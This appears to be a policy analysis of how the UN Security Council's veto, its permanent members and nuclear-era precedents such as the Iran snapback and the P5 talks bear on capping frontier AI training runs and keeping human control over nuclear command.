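Here C is the size of the run, N the number of H100-equivalents, s the number of calculations each can do per second (about 10^15), u the share of that speed achieved in practice (say 40 per cent), and 86,400 the number of seconds in a day. Colossus 2, with about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, would reach the cap in 25 days. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, with 81,000, would take about a year if used for nothing else. After the expansion that Epoch AI projects for early 2028, it would take seven months.

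The cap therefore needs the following parties.

| Party | Why the cap needs it | Position in the Council |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its companies could break the cap within weeks | Veto |
| China | It could break the cap within a year, or sooner by pooling sites | Veto |
| Developers and cloud companies | They know what the chips are doing | None |
| Taiwan | It makes almost every leading chip | Not a UN member |
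| South Korea | It makes most of the memory | No veto |
| Netherlands and Japan | They make the machines and materials | No veto |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | They could host a run that others forbid | No veto |
| Malaysia and other transit countries | They could let chips through to a cheat | No veto |

Of the five permanent members, only the United States and China are indispensable to the cap. Google DeepMind's London operation is important, but its parent company is American, so American consent would cover it. France's Mistral is too small to come near the cap, and Russia lacks the chips. Most of the parties the cap needs have no veto.

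If the United States and China both kept to the cap, the suppliers would be needed mainly to stop a third country from building up enough chips to ignore it. If one of the two cheated, the suppliers would be the best means of enforcement, but they might have to cut off their largest customer. South Korea and the Netherlands have restricted sales to China under American pressure, but nobody has asked them to restrict sales to the United States.

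The host countries matter because a developer does not have to be where its chips are. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the researcher Lennart Heim notes that users of AI chips, unlike users of missiles, can "dial in remotely". Transit countries matter because chips are easy to move. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses ways to check where a chip is, which would help to catch smugglers. But a regulator enforcing a cap would also need to know what the chip was computing.

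China might give up little by accepting this cap. Epoch AI's highest estimate for a Chinese model in its 2025 data is 1.5 × 10^25 calculations, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, so a Chinese developer could increase that number almost seventyfold before reaching the cap. American companies would reach it much sooner, and AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that an American slowdown must come with reciprocal Chinese restraint.

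Parrack (2026) is less worried, and argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is about nine times as much computing power, which would survive a slower pace of research. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its chips when American companies could not. This objection is serious, because China's pooled chips would be enough for one very capable laboratory, despite its large national disadvantage. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies about 2 million in all. OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million.

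A Chapter VII resolution would help by binding the Dutch, Korean, Gulf and Malaysian governments all at once, though Taiwan would have to comply voluntarily. The Council would still depend on those governments' customs and export licensing offices, which a reluctant government can easily understaff.

### Did the seats ever match the bomb?

Governments signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, twenty days before the first nuclear test, and most of the delegates who agreed to the Security Council's permanent seats had never heard of the bomb. The Council was therefore not designed to manage nuclear weapons, although a common defence of the five permanent members is that they were the right group for nuclear weapons and so may be the right group for AI. The Stimson Center reports that President Lee of South Korea told the Council in 2025 that managing the nuclear threat had been the UN's central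 concern at its founding, which is true of the UN's first months of work.

It took 26 years for the permanent members and the recognised nuclear powers to become the same five countries. The United States was the only nuclear power in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and the People's Republic of China in 1964, but the government on Taiwan, which had no bomb, kept the Chinese seat until October 1971.

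The five permanent members are also the five nuclear-weapon states under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), partly because of how the treaty defines the term. The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and only five countries had. India, which tested a device in 1974, does not meet the definition, and neither do Pakistan, North Korea or Israel, though all four are believed to have nuclear weapons.

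This history weakens the complaint that the Council is useless for AI because its permanent seats don't match the countries that lead the technology. The seats didn't match the nuclear powers at first either. But the later match on nuclear weapons gives little reason to expect one on AI. Britain tested its bomb seven years after America and still became a nuclear power, because an old bomb destroys a city as well as a new one. A model seven years behind the frontier would not make a country a frontier AI power. A treaty can also date a nuclear explosion, whereas there is no agreed test for when a country has acquired frontier AI. A treaty that closed the list of frontier AI powers today would probably recognise two countries, or three if it gave Britain credit for DeepMind.

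### What the other three could add

The argument that the mismatch disqualifies the five permanent members is that Britain, France and Russia would be promising restraint over systems they do not have, while countries whose help is essential would be left out. The three could also ask for concessions in exchange for consent that the cap does not need.

The counterargument is that a country without a frontier AI laboratory can still be useful, and may even be a better judge because it lacks one. Ireland had no nuclear weapons when it proposed the 1961 General Assembly resolution that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government whose companies lead in AI has reasons to prefer weak rules, and its rival will not trust its tests.

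Britain can probably help most, at least as a tester, and has already offered other countries its institute's help. China might not accept the institute's findings, because Britain is a close American ally and shares intelligence with the United States. A joint test with Chinese experts would be more convincing than a test by Britain alone. Narayan argues that Britain has a selfish reason to try, because capable models spread openly and no country can isolate itself from them.

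France is better placed to mediate. It has shown that it can bring American and Chinese officials together, and having a French developer, Mistral, gives it some understanding of how rules burden a developer. France also has its own interest in the outcome, because Mistral is behind and would gain from a cap that stopped only the leading developers.

The claim about legitimacy is the weakest of the three. A cap agreed by the United States and China alone would look like a cartel to many countries. Council approval would help, but mostly because of the ten elected members. India, Brazil and most African governments already think the permanent seats are out of date, so they are unlikely to consider a rule fairer because Britain and France also voted for it.

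Russia can offer little as a tester or mediator. Its contribution to a cap would be a promise not to host a forbidden training run or buy smuggled chips. At present, that promise would require Russia to give up almost nothing and would barely strengthen the cap. It would become more valuable if computing power became cheap enough for Russia to reach the cap, or if a Chinese or Gulf company looked for a country outside the agreement to host a run.

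## What the veto would do to Council action on AI

Russia could add little to a cap on training runs, but Russia, Britain or France could each veto a Council resolution that imposed one. The veto lets a permanent member stop the Council from acting against it or anyone it protects. It also gives that member a reason to stay in a body that might otherwise act against it.

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, lacked that second safeguard. In February 1933 its Assembly voted 42 to 1 for a report that rejected Japan's seizure of Manchuria. Japan's vote did not count, because it was a party to the dispute. A month later Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League, and its army stayed in Manchuria. No permanent member has ever left the Security Council. Even the Trump administration, which has pulled out of several international bodies, has kept the US seat, though a seat has benefits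 besides the veto.

A training cap cannot work without the United States and China, so a body that either country had left could not impose an effective one. The veto keeps both countries in the Council, but it also protects nearly all the developers that the cap would restrict.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States once tried to remove this protection. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, license the rest and send inspectors everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. Violators would face swift punishment that no permanent member could veto, though the veto would remain in all other matters.

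The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, a ban on atomic weapons and then controls, and it refused to give up the veto. Most UN members sided with Washington at the time, so without a veto Moscow could expect to lose any vote on whether it had cheated. The commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council draft endorsing the commission's proposals.

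The plan failed partly because of the veto clause, but also because Stalin was already building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Still, Dean Acheson, who had led work on an earlier version of the plan, thought the punishment clause added nothing to it and would almost certainly prevent Soviet acceptance. His argument was a good one, because if a great power breaks such an agreement, the others must decide whether to confront it, and a voting rule cannot make that decision safer. An AI treaty that let nine Council members punish the United States for a forbidden training run would have the same defect, and the United States would not sign it.

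### Cheap meetings and expensive decisions

Two Council votes on Iran in 2026 had the same result, with eleven members in favour, China and Russia against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The first, on 9 June, was on whether to hold a meeting about UN sanctions on Iran, which China and Russia say no longer exist. This vote was procedural, so the veto did not apply. The meeting went ahead, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. On 17 September, China and Russia vetoed an American draft that would have kept a panel of experts monitoring those sanctions for another year, as Lederer (2026) reported in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*.

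The same fifteen members discussed loss of control of AI six days later. To stop that meeting, the United States or Russia would have needed to persuade at least six other members not to support it. That rarely works. Of the 21 procedural votes that Security Council Report counted between 1990 and early 2018, 18 passed, five of them with exactly nine votes. A permanent member also cannot force a meeting on the others. Russia asked for one on Ukraine in May 2019, but only five members supported it, according to *20 May 2019 meeting on Ukraine, requested by Russia* (Sievers and Daws, 2019).

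The veto would not apply to creating a working group on AI, like the one Yi Zeng proposed in 2023, if the Council treated the step as procedural. Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* notes that in 1949 the General Assembly recommended treating the creation of subsidiary bodies this way. In 1959 the Council set up a subcommittee on Laos despite a Soviet vote against it, because the president declared the matter procedural. Nine members could try the same approach with AI. But a permanent member could dispute that the matter is procedural, and *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* explains that a president's ruling cannot settle such a dispute. Under a 1945 understanding among the great powers, members vote on whether the matter is procedural, and a permanent member can veto that vote too. Even if the Council created the working group, it would learn little about American laboratories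 if the United States boycotted it.

### Two votes on incident reports

Suppose an elected member drafts a binding resolution requiring every state to make its frontier developers report serious AI incidents within three days, and to warn any other state affected. The table shows two ways the vote could go.

| | Vote A | Vote B |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 14: all except the United States | 9: China, Britain, France and six elected members |
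| Against | 1: the United States | 2: elected members |
| Abstaining | 0 | 4: the United States, Russia and two elected members |
| Result | Fails | Adopted, and binds all states |

The draft has five more supporters in vote A than in vote B but still fails. In vote B it passes and binds the United States, which did not vote for it. If one of the nine supporters in vote B had abstained, the draft would have failed without a veto. Once a sponsor has nine votes, it should therefore stop looking for more and try to persuade the hostile permanent member to abstain instead of voting "no". That would probably require concessions in the wording, such as letting each government define a serious incident for itself.

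Now suppose a serious incident has happened, and a second draft orders the host government to suspend the laboratory until outside experts have checked it. If the laboratory is in California or Hangzhou, the host can veto the draft. If it is in a country without a permanent seat, the host has at most one vote in fifteen, and the result depends on whether a permanent member is willing to protect it. A permanent member would probably protect a Gulf data centre that was full of American chips and rented by an American company, but probably not a developer that had moved, to avoid regulation elsewhere, to a country without powerful allies.

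The Council is thus strongest where there is least frontier AI, at least until training becomes cheap enough for more countries to do it.

### When the five agreed, and why they stopped

North Korea was a country of the second kind, at least for a while. The Council repeatedly imposed sanctions on it between its first nuclear test in October 2006 and December 2017, each time unanimously. All five permanent members wanted to keep the number of nuclear powers small, and none had a stake in North Korea's bomb. China, which accounted for most of North Korea's trade, negotiated each text with the United States and could remove anything that might bring down the North Korean government.

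In the last of these resolutions, the Council promised to restrict North Korea's oil imports further if it tested another intercontinental missile. North Korea did so in March 2022, and in May the United States proposed the cuts. Thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the draft. The danger had grown since 2017, but relations among the five permanent members had worsened because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the rivalry between the United States and China had hardened. In March 2024 Russia alone vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The panel had been looking into reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons, so Russia had a direct interest in ending its work.

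Two other vetoes show that a draft can fail even if it contains no sanctions. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft from Ireland and Niger that asked the Council to consider climate change more systematically in its work on conflicts, and asked the Secretary-General for a report. The draft would not have required any country to cut its emissions, and 113 states sponsored it. Twelve members voted in favour, India and Russia voted against, and China abstained. Russia objected that the Council was the wrong place to deal with climate change. It now makes the same objection about AI, and a sponsor cannot overcome that kind of objection by making a text milder.

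In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a draft resolution reminding states of their duty under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. Russia had accepted that duty long before, but the United States had recently accused it of developing such a weapon. Russia vetoed the draft, China abstained and the other thirteen members voted in favour. Russia said the text should have covered all weapons in space, and in May it offered its own draft, which got only seven votes. An AI resolution that repeated a harmless principle, such as human control, could fail in the same way if it came just after an accident at one country's laboratory, because that country's government would read it as an accusation.

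The five permanent members kept consenting to Council action longest when its target was outside their group and they got on well enough to bargain. Terrorists who misuse AI to cause a catastrophe would still be an outside target, but a leading American or Chinese company that lost control of its AI would be based in a permanent member.

### Reversing the veto

A veto preserves whatever happens when the Council does nothing. Normally that means no new rule. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran found a way to change this. Iran accepted limits and inspections in exchange for relief from UN sanctions, and the other parties worried that, if Iran cheated, one of the five would veto new sanctions, as Just Security, an American legal site, explains. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore contained a "snapback" clause. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three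 European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, set out how it worked:

1. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council then had thirty days to vote on a draft that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member offered one within ten days, the president had to.
3. If the Council did not adopt the draft, six earlier sanctions resolutions applied again automatically.

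All fifteen members voted for an arrangement that let a single permanent member's veto restore the sanctions, rather than block them as it would under the usual procedure.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025. On 19 September the draft to continue the relief got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It needed nine votes in favour to pass, so it failed without a veto. Without the clause, the Council would have had to vote on new sanctions in the ordinary way. If its members had split the same way, China and Russia would have vetoed the sanctions despite nine votes in favour.

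China and Russia did not accept the result. A week later they proposed extending the deal's timetable by six months, and lost by the same margin. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that Russia's representative then told the Council "there will be no snapback". The sanctions returned on 27 September. Almost a year later the sanctions committee had no chair and no experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The American draft of September 2026 was meant to preserve the expert panel's mandate, but it needed an ordinary vote, so Russia and China could veto it. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that after they did, the United States said it would concentrate on getting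 the committee a chair and updating the sanctions list.

An AI agreement almost certainly could not use the same design against the United States or China. The five permanent members accepted the clause in 2015 because Iran was the target. Neither the United States nor China would approve in advance a penalty on itself that the other could trigger alone. They might accept a milder version in which a violation by one released the other from its own limits, but an ordinary treaty can provide for that without the Council.

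The clause would suit third countries better. The Council could forbid the sale of advanced chips to any state that hosted a training run above the cap, suspend the ban for states that admitted inspectors, and let either the United States or China end the suspension. Both would then have a quick way to stop a run that threatened them. Each might also abuse this power to hurt the other's commercial partners, so the text would have to define what counts as evidence. It would also have to specify who may end the suspension. When the United States tried to restore the Iran sanctions in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, nearly all the other members replied that it no longer had the right to do so.

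The lawyer David Caron pointed out that ending a Council measure normally takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. He suggested that the Council include a different voting rule for ending a measure in the resolution that creates it. A lawyer at one permanent member's mission dismissed the idea, according to Opinio Juris' *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* (2015), but the five permanent members later accepted something close to it. The sanctions on North Korea have no end date and are still in force, but the panel that monitored them needed annual renewal and no longer exists. A committee on AI incidents would be much safer with an open-ended mandate, although a doubtful member would probably insist on annual renewal in return for abstaining.

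### A treaty with two vetoes

Some researchers would bypass the Council but keep the veto. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, a thousandth of the cap discussed earlier, and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

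An Executive Council runs the system, and at first its only members are the United States and China. It decides by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. Scher and colleagues reason that no AI agreement is viable without both countries, and that the rules can change quickly if only a few states have to consent. Powerful states, including the Security Council's permanent members, will join only if the treaty serves their security and economic interests. The draft leaves open which other countries might get a seat on the Executive Council.

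Two veto holders are easier to satisfy than five. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, two would both accept it 64 per cent of the time, and all five would accept it only 33 per cent of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, because China and Russia often vote together, as do Britain, France and the United States.

The more important difference is that disagreement among Security Council members means no limit exists, whereas under the draft treaty the ban is already in force, so a member that vetoes a change keeps the ban as it is. Smaller training runs need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and either can refuse.

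The head of the technical body can tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it. A fixed limit weakens as training becomes more efficient, and either country could block the correction. The Executive Council must also approve "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites by consensus, so it seems that either country could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country use its own satellites and spies.

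Enforcement under the draft treaty would also work differently from the nuclear system. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation, but only the Security Council can impose UN sanctions for it. An AI agency built on that model would face the Council's vetoes at the last step. Under the draft treaty, states would act directly, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting a project. This avoids the veto, but if the United States and China accused each other of cheating, no higher authority could settle the dispute. A body with two members is also fragile. Wasil and colleagues describe the joint commission for the American-Russian nuclear treaty New START, which decided by consensus and could do nothing once Russia stopped taking part.

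And the treaty would first have to come into force, which requires the consent of the same two governments. The proposal admits that the political will does not exist yet.

### Taking a veto to the General Assembly

When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter in an emergency special session. Under the 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, any nine Council members can call a session, and nobody can veto the call because it is procedural. The Assembly can recommend almost any measure, including the use of force, but cannot order states to carry it out.

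Whether states follow a General Assembly recommendation depends on which countries back it. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed Council action over their attack on Egypt. The Assembly demanded a ceasefire and created a UN force, and both countries withdrew, mainly because the United States was threatening the British currency. In March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw.

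An emergency session on AI could recommend that all states report AI incidents, and many would probably comply. It could also ask the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines to stop supplying a government that refused to contain a dangerous system. If that government were the United States, no other country could apply the kind of pressure that Washington put on Britain in 1956, and several suppliers depend on the United States for military protection.

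Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of any veto. It met on 1 October 2026 to discuss the vetoes on the Iran panel, but the vetoes stood. China's representative said his country had voted to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong", and the Assembly's president was to send the Council a summary of the debate, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The rule has not deterred Russia, which had to explain its North Korea veto to the Assembly in 2022 and vetoed again in 2024.

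Having to explain a veto publicly would deter some governments more than others. Trump has already attacked international oversight of AI in the General Assembly, so defending a veto there would hardly trouble him. China would have more to lose, because it relies on developing countries' votes for its own AI resolutions. If many of them wanted a rule on incident reports, China might prefer to abstain, which is all the sponsor would need from it.

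## The nuclear talks among the five as a precedent

The five permanent members also hold talks on nuclear weapons, known to diplomats as the P5 process, in which nobody votes. The process has survived the war in Ukraine. If the same five governments ever discuss frontier AI in private, they may well use it as their starting model.

### How the talks work

Des Browne, then Britain's defence secretary, proposed the talks in February 2008 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. He wanted the five to study together how inspectors could check that a country had dismantled its warheads. Their officials first met in London on 3 and 4 September 2009. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026), a collection of official texts, shows that they also discussed nuclear doctrine, accidents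 and the definition of nuclear terms.

The process has no charter, staff or headquarters. The five take turns coordinating it and calling the meetings, each for about a year. Russia passed the task to China in 2024, Britain took it on in September 2025, and France followed in 2026. Any joint text needs the consent of all five. According to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), governments sometimes send undersecretaries or deputy ministers and sometimes technical experts, but heads of state have never attended.

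The timetable of the talks depends largely on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article VI obliges the treaty's parties to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament, and the countries without the bomb agreed not to acquire it partly in return for that promise. About every five years the parties hold a review conference, where the other countries ask the five what they have done. The 2010 conference agreed on an action plan, and that success gave the new talks momentum, according to the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a series of commentaries. The five then met every year for several years, and much of their discussion was about how to report to the next conference.

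### What the five have produced

The most tangible product of the talks is a glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms. The five set up a working group on it in Paris in 2011, put China in charge, and published it in time for the 2015 review conference. They did need shared definitions. *Weishe*, the usual Chinese word for "deterrence", can also mean coercion, so a Chinese officer might hear a threat in an American phrase meant to sound defensive. But many of the glossary's definitions were already in use at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

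A shared definition does not settle a dispute either. The five agreed in the 1990s that the nuclear test-ban treaty forbids any test explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear reaction, however small. Arms Control Today reports that in October 2026 an American official still accused China and Russia of having carried out such tests.

The exchanges on doctrine, meaning each country's stated policy on when it might use nuclear weapons, have been less productive. After a meeting of experts in Dubai in December 2024, China reported a "candid discussion" that would help avoid misunderstanding. Sahil Shah, writing for the European Leadership Network in April 2026, found that the exchanges had hardly developed. Delegations give formal presentations, which reveal little about how the others interpret them and don't address the gap between a government's declared policy and the forces it is visibly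 building. Shah suggests that each delegation explain how it understands another country's doctrine and let that country correct it.

The process has not turned proposals on doctrine into negotiations either. In 2024 China proposed that the five conclude a treaty promising not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, or at least issue a political statement saying the same, according to Salisbury CND's *President of the NPT Review Conference responds to push for NFU*. The five have done neither. China has had a no-first-use policy since 1964, so the treaty would have required little of it, while the other four would have had to change their doctrines.

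The best-known product of the talks is the joint statement of 3 January 2022, which the five leaders issued without meeting. They affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as MIA's *Five permanent Security Council members issue statement on nukes* reported. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985, but China, Britain and France had never joined the two larger powers in saying them. The statement did not require any of the five to give up weapons or change its plans.

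### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days after the statement, and three days later President Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto a higher state of alert. The statement had not stopped him from using nuclear weapons as a threat, but it let other governments cite his own promise, which Russia publicly reaffirmed that November. It seems fair to expect about the same from similar statements.

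Britain, France and the United States stopped treating the talks as normal business. Shah writes that Britain has been cautious since then about widening the agenda or sending more senior officials. But all three kept attending, even while Russia was in the chair. Officials from all five states met in Riyadh on 29 February 2024 and in Geneva that July. Between the two meetings, Russia vetoed the renewal of the Council's expert panel on North Korea. The talks lasted partly because they required little of the participants.

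The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists no joint publication by all five since January 2022. The 2026 review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, ended without an agreed outcome, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on what to say about Iran's nuclear programme. It was the third review conference in a row to end that way.

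The five also disagreed about the purpose of their talks. The day before the conference ended, the United States, Britain and France urged all five to begin talks on strategic stability, meaning ways to reduce each side's reasons to strike first. China had already refused. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report that China's head of disarmament, Sun Xiaobo, called the American idea an attempt to shift responsibility for disarmament onto others and said China had "no interest" in it. Shah thinks the P5 process was never suited to such negotiations. He calls it a consultative forum and warns that treating it as more would undermine the practical work it can do.

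The five met again in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, with France as chair. France had said in April that it wanted to discuss strategic risk reduction, a halt to producing fissile material for nuclear weapons, the test-ban treaty and a future security framework. None of the five has publicly described what happened, and the meeting is known mainly from diplomats who spoke anonymously to Arms Control Today.

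Meanwhile, the Trump administration was talking to China separately about nuclear weapons. In November it pushed for a discussion of nuclear cuts at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, according to Höller's *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) described plans for the three presidents to meet there, without Britain or France. Even on nuclear weapons, which all five have, the United States sought to bargain in a smaller group.

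### Human control of nuclear launch

The five have also come closer to a common promise about AI in nuclear weapons than about any other use of AI. All of them depend on nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that detect an attack, inform the leader and carry a launch order. AI could help sort signals from satellites and radars, but it could also raise a false alarm or speed up the process until a leader has only minutes to question the advice.

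In a paper for the 2022 review conference, the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same, but neither did so at the time. That September about sixty countries endorsed the principle at a summit on military AI in Seoul, but the three Western powers were the only permanent members among them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025).

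China moved in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a real step, though narrower than the Western promise. The Western text also covers the information that leads to a decision, and a president who presses the button personally because an AI system has wrongly reported incoming missiles has not kept much control. (Xi and Donald Trump discussed military AI again in November 2026.)

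Russia has made no comparable promise about AI. Its published doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president but does not address how far machines may shape that decision. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system intended to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the leadership. That may make Russia more reluctant to discuss automation, though its diplomats have given other reasons.

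In December 2025 the full General Assembly voted on the principle. Resolution 80/23 demanded that "human control and oversight" be maintained over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. None of the five voted for it. The table gives their reasons as explained in *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

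| | Earlier commitment | Vote on resolution 80/23 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | With Britain and France in 2022; with China in 2024 | Against | The text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command |
| Britain, France | With the United States in 2022 | Against | The same |
| China | With the United States in 2024 | Abstained | Similar to the Western reason |
| Russia | None specific to AI | Against | The nuclear powers should discuss it first |

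The Western objection has some merit, since better analysis might expose a false alarm. But a government can use AI for that and still keep a human in control, so the resolution's lack of praise for AI seems a weak reason for a government to vote against its own policy. The resolution also urged the nuclear powers to publish national policies on the subject, and the Western governments may have wanted to prevent further demands from the Assembly. The American delegation stated this concern openly when it reversed its 2024 position and opposed a companion resolution on military AI. It warned of a slide towards a "global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

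Russia's reason would be more convincing if the nuclear powers were discussing AI among themselves. The Future of Life Institute wrote in February 2025 that the official P5 process, which Russia had just chaired for a year, did not cover AI's role in nuclear weapons. In April 2026 Shah still found no structured discussion of AI among the five and recommended a working group with technologists in the delegations.

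Attempts at a declaration by all five have failed. Experts at an unofficial meeting in June 2024 noted that the five had failed to agree even on a general statement that humans must remain responsible for decisions on nuclear use. At the 2026 review conference, the first draft of the final document referred to human control over nuclear weapons, but the president's fourth revision dropped the reference, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed earlier drafts' language on AI in nuclear command.

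The five could not agree to promise jointly that they would never let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, though four of them had already said so in some form. This is discouraging because the promise is easy to keep. No leader wants to hand that decision to a machine, and a country that refused to do so would lose little. A joint statement on frontier AI would require more of the United States and China, because it would concern systems on which their companies compete.

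### The Normandy P5 Initiative

Experts meeting unofficially have gone further than the governments. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy set up the Normandy P5 Initiative to bring together experts from the five countries to discuss nuclear risks. The name comes from a peace manifesto that Nobel laureates and other thinkers issued in Normandy in 2019. The participants, who included former officials, military specialists, scholars and AI experts, did not speak for their governments.

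The experts held one session on AI and nuclear command in Geneva in December 2023. It went well enough for the organisers to make AI the subject of the next year's work, which began with an online meeting on 24 June 2024. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) attributes the five governments' caution to secrecy, competition, a belief that the technology was not mature, and even denial that there were risks. The experts also worried that aides would trust AI too much when using it to brief a leader, which a rule covering only the launch order would not prevent.

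They thought a joint declaration on human responsibility was still achievable if governments kept it apart from their other quarrels. The P5 process would be the obvious place to discuss it, if governments sent people who understood the subject. The leaders would have to give strong direction.

The last roundtable took place in Geneva on 5 and 6 December 2024, and the organisers published their summary the following February. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) records the view that humans must always decide on the use of nuclear weapons and that nobody should automate a launch. It also has practical suggestions:

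- each country reviews its own nuclear systems for ways they could fail;
- the five add AI terms to their nuclear glossary;
- they set up a quick way to contact each other if an AI system malfunctions or causes doubt;
- they write joint guidelines against AI systems that could start a pre-emptive strike automatically.

One observation went much further: no military system should use neural networks, the kind of AI behind large language models, because they are unpredictable. All five countries' armed forces are interested in such systems, so no government was likely to accept this. It is also unclear how many of the experts agreed with it. Both summaries say they are not consensus documents, and the organisers noted "several conflicting views" in December. The experts therefore agreed on less than the list of recommendations suggests.

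The Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group turned the ideas into a proposal. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, helped pay for the meetings. The two groups want the five leaders to follow up the 2022 statement with one on human control, which the Security Council would then endorse. They say this should be achievable because all five have made similar statements alone or in small groups, but that overstates Russia's position. Their proposed order is sensible, because a text the five had already agreed on would be vetoed only if one of them changed its mind.

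Their brief also acknowledges that verification is difficult. A promise of human control over launch would rest on trust, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot see an algorithm, and governments will not show each other the software that runs their nuclear forces. Frontier AI is slightly easier to monitor because large training runs need data centres that outsiders can find.

### What could carry over to frontier AI

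The nuclear talks have always had the same five members, so they don't have to negotiate who will attend each meeting. Officials get to know their counterparts, and the five have extended this to younger experts through a Young Professionals Network. Talks on AI could use the same membership immediately. This would include three countries without leading AI developers, but their presence might make the talks easier to begin, since neither Washington nor Beijing would have to be seen asking the other for a meeting.

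Low publicity could help too. An American official might tell a Chinese one privately about a near-accident at a laboratory but never mention it in the Council, where other members would use the admission against American companies. But the public cannot tell a useful private meeting from a wasted one, as with the October 2026 talks. Secrecy would also suit companies that prefer not to disclose their failures, which was part of what France objected to when it brought their chief executives before the Council.

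A glossary would be more valuable for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because governments still have no agreed definition of an AI incident or a frontier model. But the nuclear glossary took four years. If the five had started one for AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they would be finishing it about now, and many of its entries would be out of date. They would do better to define ten terms in a few months and revise them every year.

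The five could also begin with a modest statement, as they did in 2022. For example, they could declare that nobody should train an AI system that its developer cannot shut down, much as the companies that signed the Paris Call have promised for their own models. This would give officials in each country something to cite when a company or another ministry wanted an exception, though it would not make any laboratory safer by itself.

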